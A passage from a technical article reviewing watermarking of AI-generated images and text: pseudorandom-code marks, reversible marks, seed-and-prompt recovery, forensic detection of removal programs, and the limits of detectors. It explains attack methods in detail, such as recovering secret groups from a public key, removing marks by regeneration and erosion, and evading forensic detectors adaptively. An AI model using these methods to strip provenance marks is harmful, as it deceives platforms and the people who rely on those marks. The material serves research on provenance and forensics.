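Tree-Ring, the first mark of this type, sets the grid's frequency components on certain concentric rings to zero. The detector checks whether those components are still unusually small after inversion. The altered grid no longer looks like ordinary random noise, and Gunn and colleagues found that this reduced the quality and variety of the pictures. The mark also cannot carry a message, so detection shows only whether the mark is present.

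Gaussian Shading, which sets only the signs of the starting numbers, avoids this if every picture has its own key, but a large service would struggle to keep track of so many keys. If the provider uses the same key and payload throughout, every picture starts from the same pattern of signs. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts this way and found them visibly more alike than unmarked ones. They also point out that the original evidence for unchanged quality seems to come from a test with a new key for every picture. *Gaussian Shading++* redesigns the method to keep the starting numbers normally distributed even with one fixed key.

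Gunn and colleagues' own mark uses a *pseudorandom code*, which uses a single key to produce a different pattern of signs each time. In its default setting, the key contains a secret list of more than 15,000 groups of three positions in the grid. The program chooses random-looking signs so that each group has an even number of minus signs. It then applies a fixed mask, flips 1.8% of the signs at random to make the pattern harder to find, and combines the resulting signs with random sizes.

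In an unmarked picture, about 50% of the groups have an even number of minus signs, give or take 0.4 percentage points. In a marked picture with 7.4% of its signs wrong, about 81% do. The detector can tolerate many more errors than that, since even with 30% of the signs wrong, 53% of the groups are still even, far more than chance would produce. With 40% wrong, the figure falls to 50.4%, and the mark is almost undetectable. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) reports that the algorithm for reading a message from this mark fails consistently as the share of wrong signs approaches half.

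In Gunn and colleagues' tests, the detector still found the mark in 94% of pictures after JPEG compression heavy enough to blur them visibly (quality 20), at a false-positive rate of 1%. The mark could reliably carry 512 bits, or about 2,500 if nobody altered the picture. It did not significantly change the usual measures of image quality. They also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It did no better than guessing which new pictures were marked, although the same network learned to recognise every other mark they tried.

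### Breaking the pseudorandom code

A mark may still be detectable even if one neural network fails to detect it, and Wang and colleagues found much better tests. Their attacks assume a version of the code in which anyone can add the mark with a public key, but detecting it requires a secret key, which contains the list of groups.

The public key assigns a row of binary digits to each position in the grid. If three positions form a secret group, adding their rows without carrying gives all zeros. For example, 0110 + 1011 = 1101, so adding a third row of 1101 gives 0000. An attacker could look for such groups by trying every combination of three positions, but there are about 730 billion combinations.

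A much quicker method is to make one list of sums of two rows and another of single rows, sort both, and look for matches. The attacker needs only a few groups, so parts of the lists are enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2²² (four million) operations, which is very little work for an ordinary computer.

In the experiment, the attack recovered an average of 5.8 secret groups per key. That is too few to reveal much about a single picture, so the attacker adds up the results over several pictures made with the same key. Wang and colleagues generated 16 pictures for each of 128 keys. The test detected 93% of the marked cases and raised no false alarms.

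A second attack exploits how the software generates keys. With groups of three, nearly every public key contains some identical rows, so the signs at those positions agree more often than they should. Checking for this excess agreement detected 96% of the marked cases, again without false alarms. Wang and colleagues propose a new way of generating keys that makes identical rows very unlikely.

Larger groups make the first attack harder. With seven positions instead of three, it takes about 2⁴⁵ operations, or roughly ten hours at a billion per second, which is still far below the 2¹²⁸ that cryptographers normally want. Larger groups also make the mark less durable, because one wrong sign is enough to spoil a group. At the same error rate, only about two thirds of groups of seven would still be even, compared with 81% of groups of three.

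The figure of 2²² doesn't apply to an outsider who has no key. A provider that does all its own marking could also keep the public key private, which would prevent these attacks. The danger is greatest where many people have to be able to add the mark, because they could also use the public key to remove it. In a test on 100 pictures, Wang and colleagues removed the mark 67% of the time when they changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, and 96% of the time with changes of up to 16. Gunn and colleagues had already warned that their parameters were too small for uses where undetectability is critical.

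The same kind of code works badly for text, where the model often has little choice of words. Wang and colleagues tried it with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At ordinary temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, even the legitimate detector could not find the mark. At 1.4, it found the mark in 60% of the outputs, but the text was hard to read and often switched between languages.

### Durable marks with a carrier

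Post-hoc marks do have a carrier to restore. *Robust reversible watermarking* aims to let the key-holder recover both the carrier and the payload exactly from an untouched file, and to preserve the payload if the file is damaged, even though the carrier is lost.

*Learning Robust Image Watermarking with Lossless Cover Recovery*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, describes a method of this type called CRMark. It uses a neural network that can run backwards without error. Each layer calculates a number from one part of the data, rounds it and adds it to another part. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the layer calculates 2.4 from the payload. It rounds this to 2 and changes the pixel to 122. On the way back, the layer calculates 2.4 from the same payload, rounds it to 2 again and subtracts it. The calculation can be as complicated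 as the designer likes, because the program never has to reverse it.

The network produces a marked picture and a small set of leftover numbers, which are required to run it backwards. Some pixel values may also fall outside the range from 0 to 255, so the program clips them to that range and records how much each one changed. It compresses the leftover numbers and this record to an average of 1,962 bits and stores them in the marked picture by prediction-error expansion, the later form of difference expansion.

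If the file is untouched, the decoder extracts the 1,962 bits, restores the out-of-range pixels and runs the network backwards to obtain the exact carrier. If the file is damaged, those bits are normally unreadable. The decoder then substitutes random values for the leftover numbers, which training has kept small, and runs the network backwards. Most of the payload is correct, but the picture is not exact.

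Chen and colleagues tested 256 × 256-pixel colour images with a 64-bit payload. Images carrying the complete mark, including the recovery data, had a PSNR of 40.90 dB. The decoder read 99.3% of the payload bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50, 93.8% after very strong blurring and 89.2% after strong random noise. At 89.2%, about 7 of the 64 bits are wrong, so a practical system would need error correction in the payload.

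CRMark restored every carrier in the test exactly. Two earlier methods, tested on larger greyscale pictures, needed on average about 57,000 and 62,000 bits of recovery data and could not restore every picture. Exact restoration depends on a training penalty that keeps the leftover numbers small. When Chen and colleagues left it out, calculations overflowed and about 10% of the pictures were not restored exactly.

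*SiGRRW* (2026) describes a way to reverse a watermark without separate recovery data. A neural network uses a simplified "guiding image", instead of the carrier itself, to calculate the change to the picture. If the marked picture produces exactly the same guiding image, the decoder can read the payload, calculate the same change and subtract it.

Suppose, as a much simpler guide, that the program rounds each pixel to the nearest ten and adds 2 to the pixel when the result is 50. A pixel of 52 rounds to 50, so it becomes 54. That also rounds to 50, so the decoder subtracts 2 and recovers 52. But a pixel of 54 would become 56, which rounds to 60, and the decoder might subtract the wrong amount. SiGRRW relies on training to prevent such mismatches. In the reported tests, the guiding images matched and the carriers were recovered exactly, but these results are weaker than the guarantee that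 difference expansion gets from its arithmetic.

SiGRRW's payload is a 256 × 256-pixel black-and-white picture (65,536 bits), and the marked images have a PSNR of 44.25 dB. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the decoder got 99.1% of the payload right, with nearly 600 pixels wrong. With a 256-bit payload, it made almost no mistakes.

The tests also show a trade-off between durability and exact recovery. SiGRRW is designed to remove the mark even from a damaged picture. After random noise, removing the mark raised the PSNR from 40.80 to 50.63 dB, measured against the carrier with the same kind of damage, but the match was not exact. A version with more emphasis on durability could not restore even undamaged files exactly. Its restored pictures had a PSNR of 56.18 dB, about what an error of one level in every sixth value would produce. As the limit for noisy channels implies, a damaged file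 may not contain enough information to specify a photograph.

### Storing the instructions instead of the pixels

Qiu and colleagues avoid this limit by using pictures that take much less information to specify. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits, but if a diffusion model made it from a text prompt, the model can make it again from the same prompt and starting noise. A standard random-number generator produces all of that noise from a short *seed*, so the seed can be stored in place of the noise.

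The mark contains a message in four parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication tag | 64 bits | Shows that a key-holder wrote the message |
| Metadata | 20 bits | Gives the number of tokens in the prompt and the length of its compressed form |
| Seed | 8 bits | Produces the random starting noise |
| Compressed prompt | varies | Gives the exact text of the prompt |

To compress the prompt, a language model predicts each token from the previous ones, and a method called arithmetic coding gives likely tokens shorter codes. A token with a predicted probability of one eighth takes about 3 bits. Qiu and colleagues compressed 593,968 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to an average of 73 bits. They also compressed 67,101 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, which are more detailed and averaged 380 bits, with a maximum of 3,259. A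 limit of 1,500 bits would be enough for all the captions and all but 115 of the prompts. Including its other three parts, the message averages about 165 bits for a caption and 472 for a detailed prompt.

When generating the picture, the program first produces random noise from the seed. It then uses an existing method, such as Gaussian Shading or the pseudorandom code, to put the message into the noise. The model turns the marked noise and the prompt into a picture. To recover the picture from a damaged copy, a verifier who shares the key does the following:

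1. Run the model backwards to estimate the starting noise.
2. Read the message from the estimate, correcting errors with the repetition or error-correcting code of the chosen method.
3. Check the authentication tag, and stop if it is wrong.
4. Decompress the prompt and produce the original noise from the seed.
5. Put the same message into that noise again and run the model forwards.

Inversion is inexact, but the verifier uses it only to read the message. The noise for the final step comes from the seed and the message, so that noise is exact as long as the verifier reads every bit of the message correctly.

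The authentication tag is meant to stop a forger from altering the stored prompt or seed so that the verifier regenerates a different "original". Without the key, the forger would have to guess a 64-bit tag. Qiu and colleagues suggest limiting each key to 2²⁴ verification attempts, which keeps the chance of success to at most about one in a trillion.

### How often recovery works

Qiu and colleagues tried the scheme with Gaussian Shading, the pseudorandom code and T2SMark, a more recent mark in the starting noise. The table shows how often the verifier recovered the complete message from 100 pictures generated from detailed prompts. The last two rows show attacks that add noise to a picture, then remove the noise with a diffusion model.

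| Change to the picture | Pseudorandom code | Gaussian Shading | T2SMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Random noise | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Blur | 99% | 74% | 100% |
| Median filter | 93% | 58% | 93% |
| CtrlRegen+ | 95% | 63% | 98% |
| Regen-Diffusion | 97% | 74% | 99% |

Gaussian Shading recovered at least 95% of the shorter MS-COCO captions in every row, and T2SMark recovered all of them. Gaussian Shading can fit more copies of a shorter message into the grid. Editing the images with OpenAI's GPT Image did more damage, and the verifier then recovered 64% to 76% of the messages, depending on the mark.

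A single uncorrected error makes the tag wrong, and the verifier then gets no picture. The percentages measure how many messages were correct. The method implies that a correct message restores every pixel, as long as the verifier can repeat the generation exactly.

That condition is strict because the verifier needs the same model, sampling settings, conversion to pixels and numerical execution. Computers round the results of calculations, so even the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors or software versions may add numbers in a different order, and after 50 steps these differences could change some pixels. The language model that decompresses the prompt must also reproduce its probabilities exactly. With this method, a provider doesn't have to archive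 any pictures, but it has to keep a working copy of every old model and the environment it ran in.

The method also works only for pictures that depend solely on the prompt and the seed. If a user uploads a photograph for the model to alter, the verifier would need that photograph too, which brings back the problem of storing millions of bits.

### The picture that comes back is marked

The verifier puts the message back into the noise before running the model, so the recovered picture contains the mark. Qiu and colleagues intend this because they want a trustworthy original to compare with a suspicious copy, for example to see whether somebody has replaced a face or a logo. Sumszyk and Steinberg studied the same goal, in which the decoder recovers the payload and the exact marked copy but not the carrier.

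The mark has little effect on measured image quality. Qiu and colleagues used FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID means a closer match. FID was 20.00 without a mark and between 20.43 and 20.51 with one. A score for how well the pictures fit their prompts also hardly changed.

The equations do, however, suggest a way to produce an unmarked picture, though Qiu and colleagues don't propose it. If r is the noise from the seed and M is the message, the two pictures are

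marked picture = Model(Embed(M, r), prompt)
unmarked counterpart = Model(r, prompt).

The verifier recovers both the seed and the prompt, so it can skip the embedding step and run the second line. It could do this even from a damaged copy. The program produced the noise r before adding the message, and the key-holder recovers it exactly, so r is a real carrier. The unmarked *picture* is not, because nobody had generated it beforehand.

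It would probably also look quite different. Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom code replace the signs of the noise values and can keep their sizes. For example, if r starts with 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and −0.5 and the message requires the signs +, +, − and −, the marked noise starts with 0.8, 1.3, −0.2 and −0.5. On average, half of the signs change, or about 8,192 out of 16,384. Changing a value's sign moves it by twice its size, and the square of that distance averages 4. Since only half the values change, the average squared difference between marked and unmarked noise is 2, the same as between two unrelated sets of random noise.

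The two pictures would have the same prompt, but there is no reason to expect the same composition. Gunn and colleagues found that pictures with the same signs look alike, which also suggests that signs strongly influence the result. This method would therefore not give someone their existing picture without the mark.

### What an 8-bit seed does to variety

An 8-bit seed has only 256 possible values. The message depends only on the prompt, the seed and the user's key, and recovery requires any other randomness in the embedding to be reproducible too, so a user who repeats the same prompt can get at most 256 different marked pictures. If the program picks seeds at random, the chance of at least one exact repeat within 20 pictures is better than even. The unmarked counterparts don't depend on the user's key, so each prompt has only 256 of them across all users.

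With Gaussian Shading, these 256 marked pictures may also be unusually similar. Qiu and colleagues scramble the message with the same mask for every picture, and the same prompt always has the same compressed form, so the signs that carry it are also the same. Only the sizes and the signs for the tag and seed change. The FID test might not reveal this, because it used one caption per photograph and so did not compare many pictures from the same prompt.

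The short seed might even let an outsider detect the mark without the key or the message. If the marking method keeps the sizes of the original noise values, anyone who knows the random-number generator can calculate all 256 possible patterns of sizes. They could then run a suspicious picture backwards to estimate its noise and check whether the sizes resemble one of those patterns. This inversion doesn't recover sizes accurately, but with 16,384 numbers even a weak resemblance would stand out from chance.

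A 64-bit seed would largely solve both problems and add only 56 bits to the message, about 12% for an average detailed prompt. Exact repeats would almost never happen, and an outsider could not try all the patterns. The unmarked counterpart would then be statistically much like any other unmarked picture from the same model and prompt, because no practical test should be able to tell the noise of a good random number generator from true randomness.

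## Does removal leave traces of its own, and must it?

A key-holder who restores the exact carrier leaves no trace, because the restored file is identical to the original. Without the key, or when the mark was made during generation and so never had a carrier, an outsider can normally only produce a new picture that looks like the marked one. The removal programs researchers have examined so far all leave statistical peculiarities in their pictures, and a classifier trained on a program's outputs can usually recognise them. In an idealised model, though, a removal program can avoid leaving any trace.

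### The guessing game

In the guessing game that Goonatilake and Ateniese use to define forensic stealth, the defender has labelled examples of clean releases and removal outputs, but not the key or the attacker's model and prompts. The defender's *advantage* is

2 × |Pr[correct guess] − ½|.

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, being right 75% of the time gives 0.5, and always being right gives 1. With unlimited computing power, the best advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. The removal program is stealthy if every efficient defender's advantage is negligible, which in cryptography means it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows.

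A single successful defender proves that a program is not stealthy. A defender who fails proves much less, because a different one might succeed.

### Where a trace can come from

If a mark is undetectable, as the pseudorandom-code marks on images aim to be, and a removal program works without the key, then no efficient test can distinguish the program's outputs for marked inputs from its outputs for clean ones. Suppose a test flagged 60% of the outputs when the inputs were marked, but only 40% when they were clean. Anyone could then look for the mark in an untouched picture by running the removal program on it and applying the test to the result, which would contradict the assumption that the mark is undetectable.

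Any trace therefore comes from the removal program, not from the mark. It can show that somebody ran the program, but not that there was a mark to remove. A photographer who tried the program on an unmarked picture would leave the same trace as a forger who used it to remove a mark.

The argument also simplifies the attacker's goal. For an undetectable mark, a removal program without the key is stealthy exactly when clean pictures still pass as clean after going through it, so researchers can check for stealth without any marked pictures. A program that does nothing would pass this check but leave the mark in place. It is hard to disrupt the mark without making other changes that a test could detect.

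The conclusion holds only if the program does not use the key, even indirectly, which rules out programs that repeatedly query the watermark detector. The marked and clean inputs must also come from the same source, because marked AI pictures and clean photographs may differ in ways unrelated to the mark.

Many marks are not undetectable in this sense. Gunn and colleagues point out that a post-hoc mark cannot be undetectable without extra assumptions, because anyone who has the original picture can tell it from an altered copy. Wang and Shang also count the green-list mark, Aaronson's mark and Kuditipudi and colleagues' marks as detectable, under a definition that lets the tester request many outputs. Wang and colleagues showed, by breaking it, that the practical pseudorandom code is detectable too if outsiders have its public key. With any of these marks, an output might contain remnants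 of the mark as well as traces of the program. For example, a program that only partly smoothed out the staircase pattern left by difference expansion would leave evidence of the mark.

### Six removal programs and 750 pictures

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six removal programs of four broad types. The first type adjusts pixels directly, the second redraws the picture with a generative model (regeneration), the third works through an image model's internal representation (inversion), and the fourth makes many small random edits (erosion).

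For three of the programs, they took 157,984 photographs, artworks and AI pictures, kept half as clean examples and ran the program on the rest. They also applied everyday edits, such as cropping, blurring and recompression, to 20,000 pictures from each half, so that the edits alone would not reveal whether a picture had been through the program. The sets for the other programs were smaller because those programs were slow, limited to one image model or not publicly available. Many of the inputs had never carried a mark. The argument about keyless programs justifies using unmarked pictures from the same source as the marked ones, but it does not automatically justify using photographs and art.

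Each program had its own detector, a standard image-recognition network retrained for the task. Goonatilake and Ateniese set each detector's threshold on separate clean pictures, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The actual rates in the test were between 0.77% and 1.12%.

In a second test, they ran five of the programs on 150 marked pictures each and counted the outputs that met all three of these conditions: the watermark detector missed the mark, the output stayed close to the marked picture, and the forensic detector missed the removal. An output counted as close if its LPIPS score, a neural network's measure of how different two pictures look, was at most 0.35, where 0 means no difference. The last four columns of the table give the number of outputs out of 150.

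| Type of program | Caught in main test | Mark lost | Close to source | Escaped detection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel adjustment | 99.92% | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration A | 99.82% | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration B | 99.95% | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Inversion A | 99.59% | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inversion B | 99.53% | – | – | – | – |
| Erosion | 99.09% | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 outputs, from the erosion program, met all three conditions. This one success doesn't make the program stealthy, since the detector caught 99% of its outputs in the main test. A program with no successes in 150 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 2%.

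Regeneration A is the most informative row. It failed to remove the mark from 149 of 150 pictures, yet its outputs were about as easy to recognise as any others. The detector evidently responds to the processing rather than to the absence of a mark.

An investigator usually won't know which program a forger used, so Goonatilake and Ateniese also trained a single detector on all six programs. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.62% of outputs overall, and from 95.14% to 99.30% depending on the program. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 82.43% overall.

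A simple classifier could also tell the programs apart using the pooled detector's internal measurements. It sorted pictures into clean ones and the six kinds of output with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from differences between the input pictures, because not every program ran on the same collection.

### Simpler explanations

A detector can score well by picking up on differences in file size rather than traces of removal in the picture itself. For the pixel-adjustment program, the clean files averaged 366 kilobytes and the processed ones 485, so file size alone helped tell them apart. Goonatilake and Ateniese measured how much it helped using the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen processed picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier that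 used only file size reached 0.765.

They then converted every picture to an uncompressed format, which made all the files the same size. The size-only classifier dropped to 0.500, while the forensic detector stayed at 0.9998. Removing metadata and saving all the files with identical settings didn't change how the detector classified any picture, so the evidence must be in the pixels.

Another possibility is that the detectors flag any picture that has passed through a generative model, since five of the six programs use one. To test this, Goonatilake and Ateniese applied lighter, harmless versions of the same operations to clean pictures. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.41% (1 of 244) and 3.98% (49 of 1,231) of these.

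This shows that light processing does not set off the detectors, but all the controls were milder than the removal programs, so the effect of heavier processing is unknown. Someone who innocently used an AI tool to redraw a whole photograph might well produce a picture that the detectors would flag as having had its mark removed.

### The effect of recompression

Recompression weakens the trace, at least for the pixel-adjustment program. The table shows how many of the program's outputs an earlier version of the detector caught after both clean and processed pictures were compressed as JPEGs. A lower quality setting means stronger compression.

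| JPEG quality | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No recompression | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

The AUC at quality 85 was still 0.994, so the detector ranked nearly all processed pictures above nearly all clean ones. But even a few high-scoring clean pictures matter at the strict threshold, and there the detector missed most of the processed pictures. Goonatilake and Ateniese expect that training on pictures with the same compression would help, but they haven't tried it.

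They also compressed the pictures twice and resized them to imitate what happens to pictures on social media. The AUC fell to 0.766 for the pixel-adjustment program but stayed at 0.995 or higher for the other five, so this kind of processing doesn't erase every trace.

### Other detectors and other marks

Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, independently reached the same conclusion, but their detection rates were much lower. They added two post-hoc marks to 5,000 photographs, ran four removal programs on the results and trained one detector for all four. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 67.5% to 99.8% of outputs, depending on the program and the mark. At 0.1%, it detected 25% to 82%.

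The detectors' design may partly explain the difference. Evennou and Kijak trained on roughly 56,000 pictures and shrank them to 224 × 224 pixels, which discards fine detail. Most of Goonatilake and Ateniese's detectors each specialised in one program, and they worked on full 512 × 512 pictures.

Evennou and Kijak also tested whether their detector was just recognising AI pictures. It flagged only 1 of 1,000 ordinary pictures from the image model FLUX. This is better evidence against that possibility than a light-processing control, although it covers only one model.

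Goonatilake and Ateniese conclude that a forger must accept either detection or visible damage. One of their results doesn't fit this well. A regeneration program removed one of the marks from 98.1% of pictures with little visible change, and the detector missed 32.5% of its outputs at the 1% threshold. If both rates hold for the same pictures, at least 30% of the outputs lost the mark and escaped detection. Their count of one success in 750 therefore reflects the strength of their detectors as much as the weakness of removal programs.

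Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RemTraceNet*, asked how many examples a detector needs. They trained a specialist detector for each of 23 processing pipelines, using only 100 processed pictures per pipeline, along with 100 clean pictures and 100 unprocessed marked ones. They tested the detectors on ten watermark configurations, five of them absent from training. On average, the detectors caught 83–88% of processed pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%.

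With only 10 examples per pipeline, detection rates were 16 to 26 percentage points lower. Doubling the number from 100 to 200 added at most about 4 points. The detectors did 0.4 to 7.8 points worse on unfamiliar marks. They did about equally well against clean pictures and untouched marked ones, so they weren't just detecting the watermark.

These rates are less precise than they look because each comparison used only 100 unprocessed pictures. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore means one false alarm, and a single unusual picture could shift the threshold. Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. On 512 × 512 pictures, the AUC for regeneration programs was about 0.98 with post-hoc marks, but only 0.76 to 0.79 with in-generation marks. The comparison is not quite fair. A picture with an in-generation mark has no carrier, so Yang and colleagues had to compare it with a different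 picture made from the same prompt.

### Unfamiliar programs and adaptive forgers

All these detectors were trained on output from the programs they were meant to detect. When Evennou and Kijak left one program out of the training set and then tested the detector on it, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.902. It stayed above 0.98 for two of the four programs but was only 0.868 and 0.767 for the other two, which also changed pictures least visibly. A forger using a new program that makes similarly faint changes therefore has a better chance of escaping detection than the headline figures suggest, at least until investigators obtain samples of its output.

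A forger can also target the forensic detector. Goonatilake and Ateniese took 6,000 pictures from a regeneration program and altered them slightly to lower the detector's score. This worked for 99.97% of them. But when they trained a new detector on the altered pictures, it separated them from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. They then targeted each new detector in turn, and no more than 1.38% of pictures escaped detection. They didn't check whether the watermark was still absent, and they tried only one regeneration program.

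The experiment shows why evading one detector doesn't prove stealth, although it may be all that a forger needs. If a platform uses a fixed detector, the forger succeeds once a picture gets past it, even if a later detector would catch the picture. Evennou and Kijak therefore advise platforms to keep their detectors private and restrict access to them.

### Honest editing and false accusations

People often remove a watermark without meaning to. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a Reuters analysis in which an ordinary crop defeated the detector for Meta's invisible mark, Content Seal. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that routine edits with diffusion models can also weaken robust marks, even when the user isn't trying to remove them.

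Such edits leave their own traces, which a forensic detector may recognise. Of Yang and colleagues' 23 pipelines, 12 are conventional signal or geometric operations, and for these a "processed" verdict means only that the operation took place. Their controls did not systematically include platforms' compression and re-encoding, so the results don't show whether a detector could tell deliberate removal from normal handling.

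Whether forensic analysis can tell that someone removed a mark depends on what ordinary pictures look like. If most people crop their pictures before posting them, evidence of cropping doesn't indicate intent, and a forger who removes a mark by cropping doesn't stand out. The same could eventually be true of regeneration if AI enhancement became a standard step in phone cameras.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. Evennou and Kijak calculate that at a rate of 0.1%, a platform that handles a million pictures a day would flag about 1,000 clean ones. Suppose that 100 of the million had been through a removal program and the detector caught 80 of them. Only about 7% of the flagged pictures would then be correctly flagged. Evennou and Kijak suggest using such a detector to choose pictures for a second review, or to monitor a small number of prominent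 accounts. Goonatilake and Ateniese warn that a score is not proof of malicious removal.

### Rewritten text

For text, the closest equivalents to removal programs are "humanizers", online tools that rewrite AI text so that AI detectors classify it as human writing. The evidence on whether rewriting leaves a trace is mixed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, missed over 96% of AI text after one such tool had rewritten it. *DAMAGE* (2025) also found that many detectors fail on rewritten text, but presented a detector trained to identify such text, which worked even on humanizers not included in its training.

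*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light paraphrasing by a small language model can make AI text easier to recognise, since the paraphrasing adds patterns of its own.

In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) report similar results for some detectors. They collected 92 passages from US federal agencies, had AI models redraft them in a stiff, typically machine-like style, and ran the drafts through an open humanizer. Three of the five detectors could hardly distinguish the drafts from the human originals, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.57, but did better on the humanized versions, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.69. The best detector did worse on the humanized versions, with its AUC falling from 0.943 to 0.864. It also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI at its default threshold.

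These comparisons use rewritten AI text and human writing, so they mix traces of the rewriting with traces of the generator. A test of whether removing a text watermark leaves detectable traces would compare rewritten marked text with ordinary unmarked text from the same model.

### Why traces are avoidable in principle

The experiments show that existing programs leave traces, but they do not show that every program must. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under certain assumptions, a remover can be perfectly stealthy. Such a remover keeps a picture's content and redraws the details that might carry the mark, using the same probabilities those details have in clean pictures.

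Let s be the content that must stay the same, such as the objects in a scene, and c the detail that may change. In clean pictures, s follows a distribution P, and the detail for a given s follows a distribution R_s. A mark with key k leaves the distribution of content unchanged but draws the detail from a different distribution, M_{k,s}. The remover keeps s and replaces c with a new detail c′, using a random rule T. It does not know the key, so the same rule must work for every key. The rule has to meet two requirements:

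1. Every replacement keeps the picture within the permitted amount of change.
2. For every key and every content s, if c follows M_{k,s}, then c′ follows R_s.

The proof is short. The remover doesn't touch the content, so s still follows P. By the second requirement, the new detail for any given s follows R_s. For discrete details, the probability of an output (s, c′) is therefore

P(s) × Σ_c M_{k,s}(c) T_s(c → c′) = P(s) × R_s(c′),

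which is exactly its probability among clean pictures. The first requirement limits the visible change.

Because the two distributions are identical, no test of the picture can distinguish them, even with unlimited computing power and the watermark key. The watermark detector flags the outputs only at its normal false-positive rate. This is the strictest kind of clean distribution because the key is held fixed, and it implies forensic stealth.

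A toy model shows that the requirements can be met. Suppose that each picture contains 1,000 binary details that are independent fair coin tosses in clean pictures, and that changing any of them makes no important visible difference. The mark sets them all to a secret pattern, and the detector reports a mark if at least 600 match it. The remover replaces all 1,000 values with new coin tosses. About 500 will match the pattern, and the chance that 600 or more do is below one in a billion. Clean pictures also have random values in these places, so the removal leaves no trace.

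### What makes a real remover difficult

The toy model assumes the remover is free to replace all of the detail. This assumption matters when the remover doesn't have the key, as a small example shows. Suppose a detail is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in clean pictures. It is 1 in 90% of pictures marked with key A, and 0 in 90% of pictures marked with key B.

Someone who knows that the key is A can restore the balance by changing four ninths of the ones to zeros and leaving every zero alone, which changes 40% of the details. A key-holder can use the same keep-or-redraw method on marked text. An outsider needs a rule that works for both keys, and the only such rule is to replace every value with a new coin toss, which changes 50%. In a real picture, replacing everything that might carry a mark could exceed the permitted amount of change.

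The remover also has to know R_s, the natural variation in detail for this particular content. An investigator or forger usually has only one version of a given scene. A generative model can produce others, but their quality depends on how well it has learned what real detail looks like. A forensic detector could learn to recognize the effects of small errors in that model.

The proposition also assumes that the mark leaves the distribution of content unchanged for each key. Marks in a diffusion model's starting noise may not satisfy this assumption, because the signs of the noise appear to influence the composition of the whole picture. If part of the mark is in the composition, a remover that preserves the composition also preserves that part.

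An approximate solution would still help a forger. If the total variation distance between outputs and ordinary releases were 0.01, nobody could guess correctly which of the two a single picture was more than 50.5% of the time. The protection weakens as the forger releases more pictures, because a defender can combine the evidence from all of them.

Goonatilake and Ateniese say they don't know how to construct the rule for Stable Diffusion or for any of the watermarks they tested, and they leave it as an open problem. They did try to steer an erosion program towards more natural-looking outputs, using two forensic detectors of their own as a guide. All 30 resulting pictures stayed close to the source. The program removed the watermark from 26 of them, but a third forensic detector, which it had not used, flagged all 26. That detector did not flag the other four, but they still carried the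 watermark.

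## If the mark is gone, does the content still show that a model made it?

Usually it does, because even a perfect removal only returns content to what the model produces without a mark. How detectable that output is depends on how much its distribution differs from that of human writing or photographs.

### The best possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to set a limit on every possible detector. Their measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the full name of the AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. If TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, then

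AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of flagged texts differ by at most TV. The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, or 1. The area under the highest curve that meets both conditions is the right-hand side of the formula.

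If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Catching 90% at that rate requires a distance of at least 0.89. The best possible AUROC can be lower than this AUROC bound. For example, the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 70% of the time is also 0.2 for a single toss, but the best AUROC for telling them apart is only 0.60.

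Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has more than one sample, such as hundreds of posts from a suspicious social media account. If the posts are independent, the distance between a collection of human posts and a collection of AI posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless human and AI posts have identical distributions.

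Suppose that 50% of human posts and 60% of a model's posts end with a question, and that the posts are otherwise alike. The distance for one post is 0.1. The table shows how well a detector could do by counting the posts that end with a question.

| Posts from the account | AUROC | AI accounts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.92 | about 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | about 95% |

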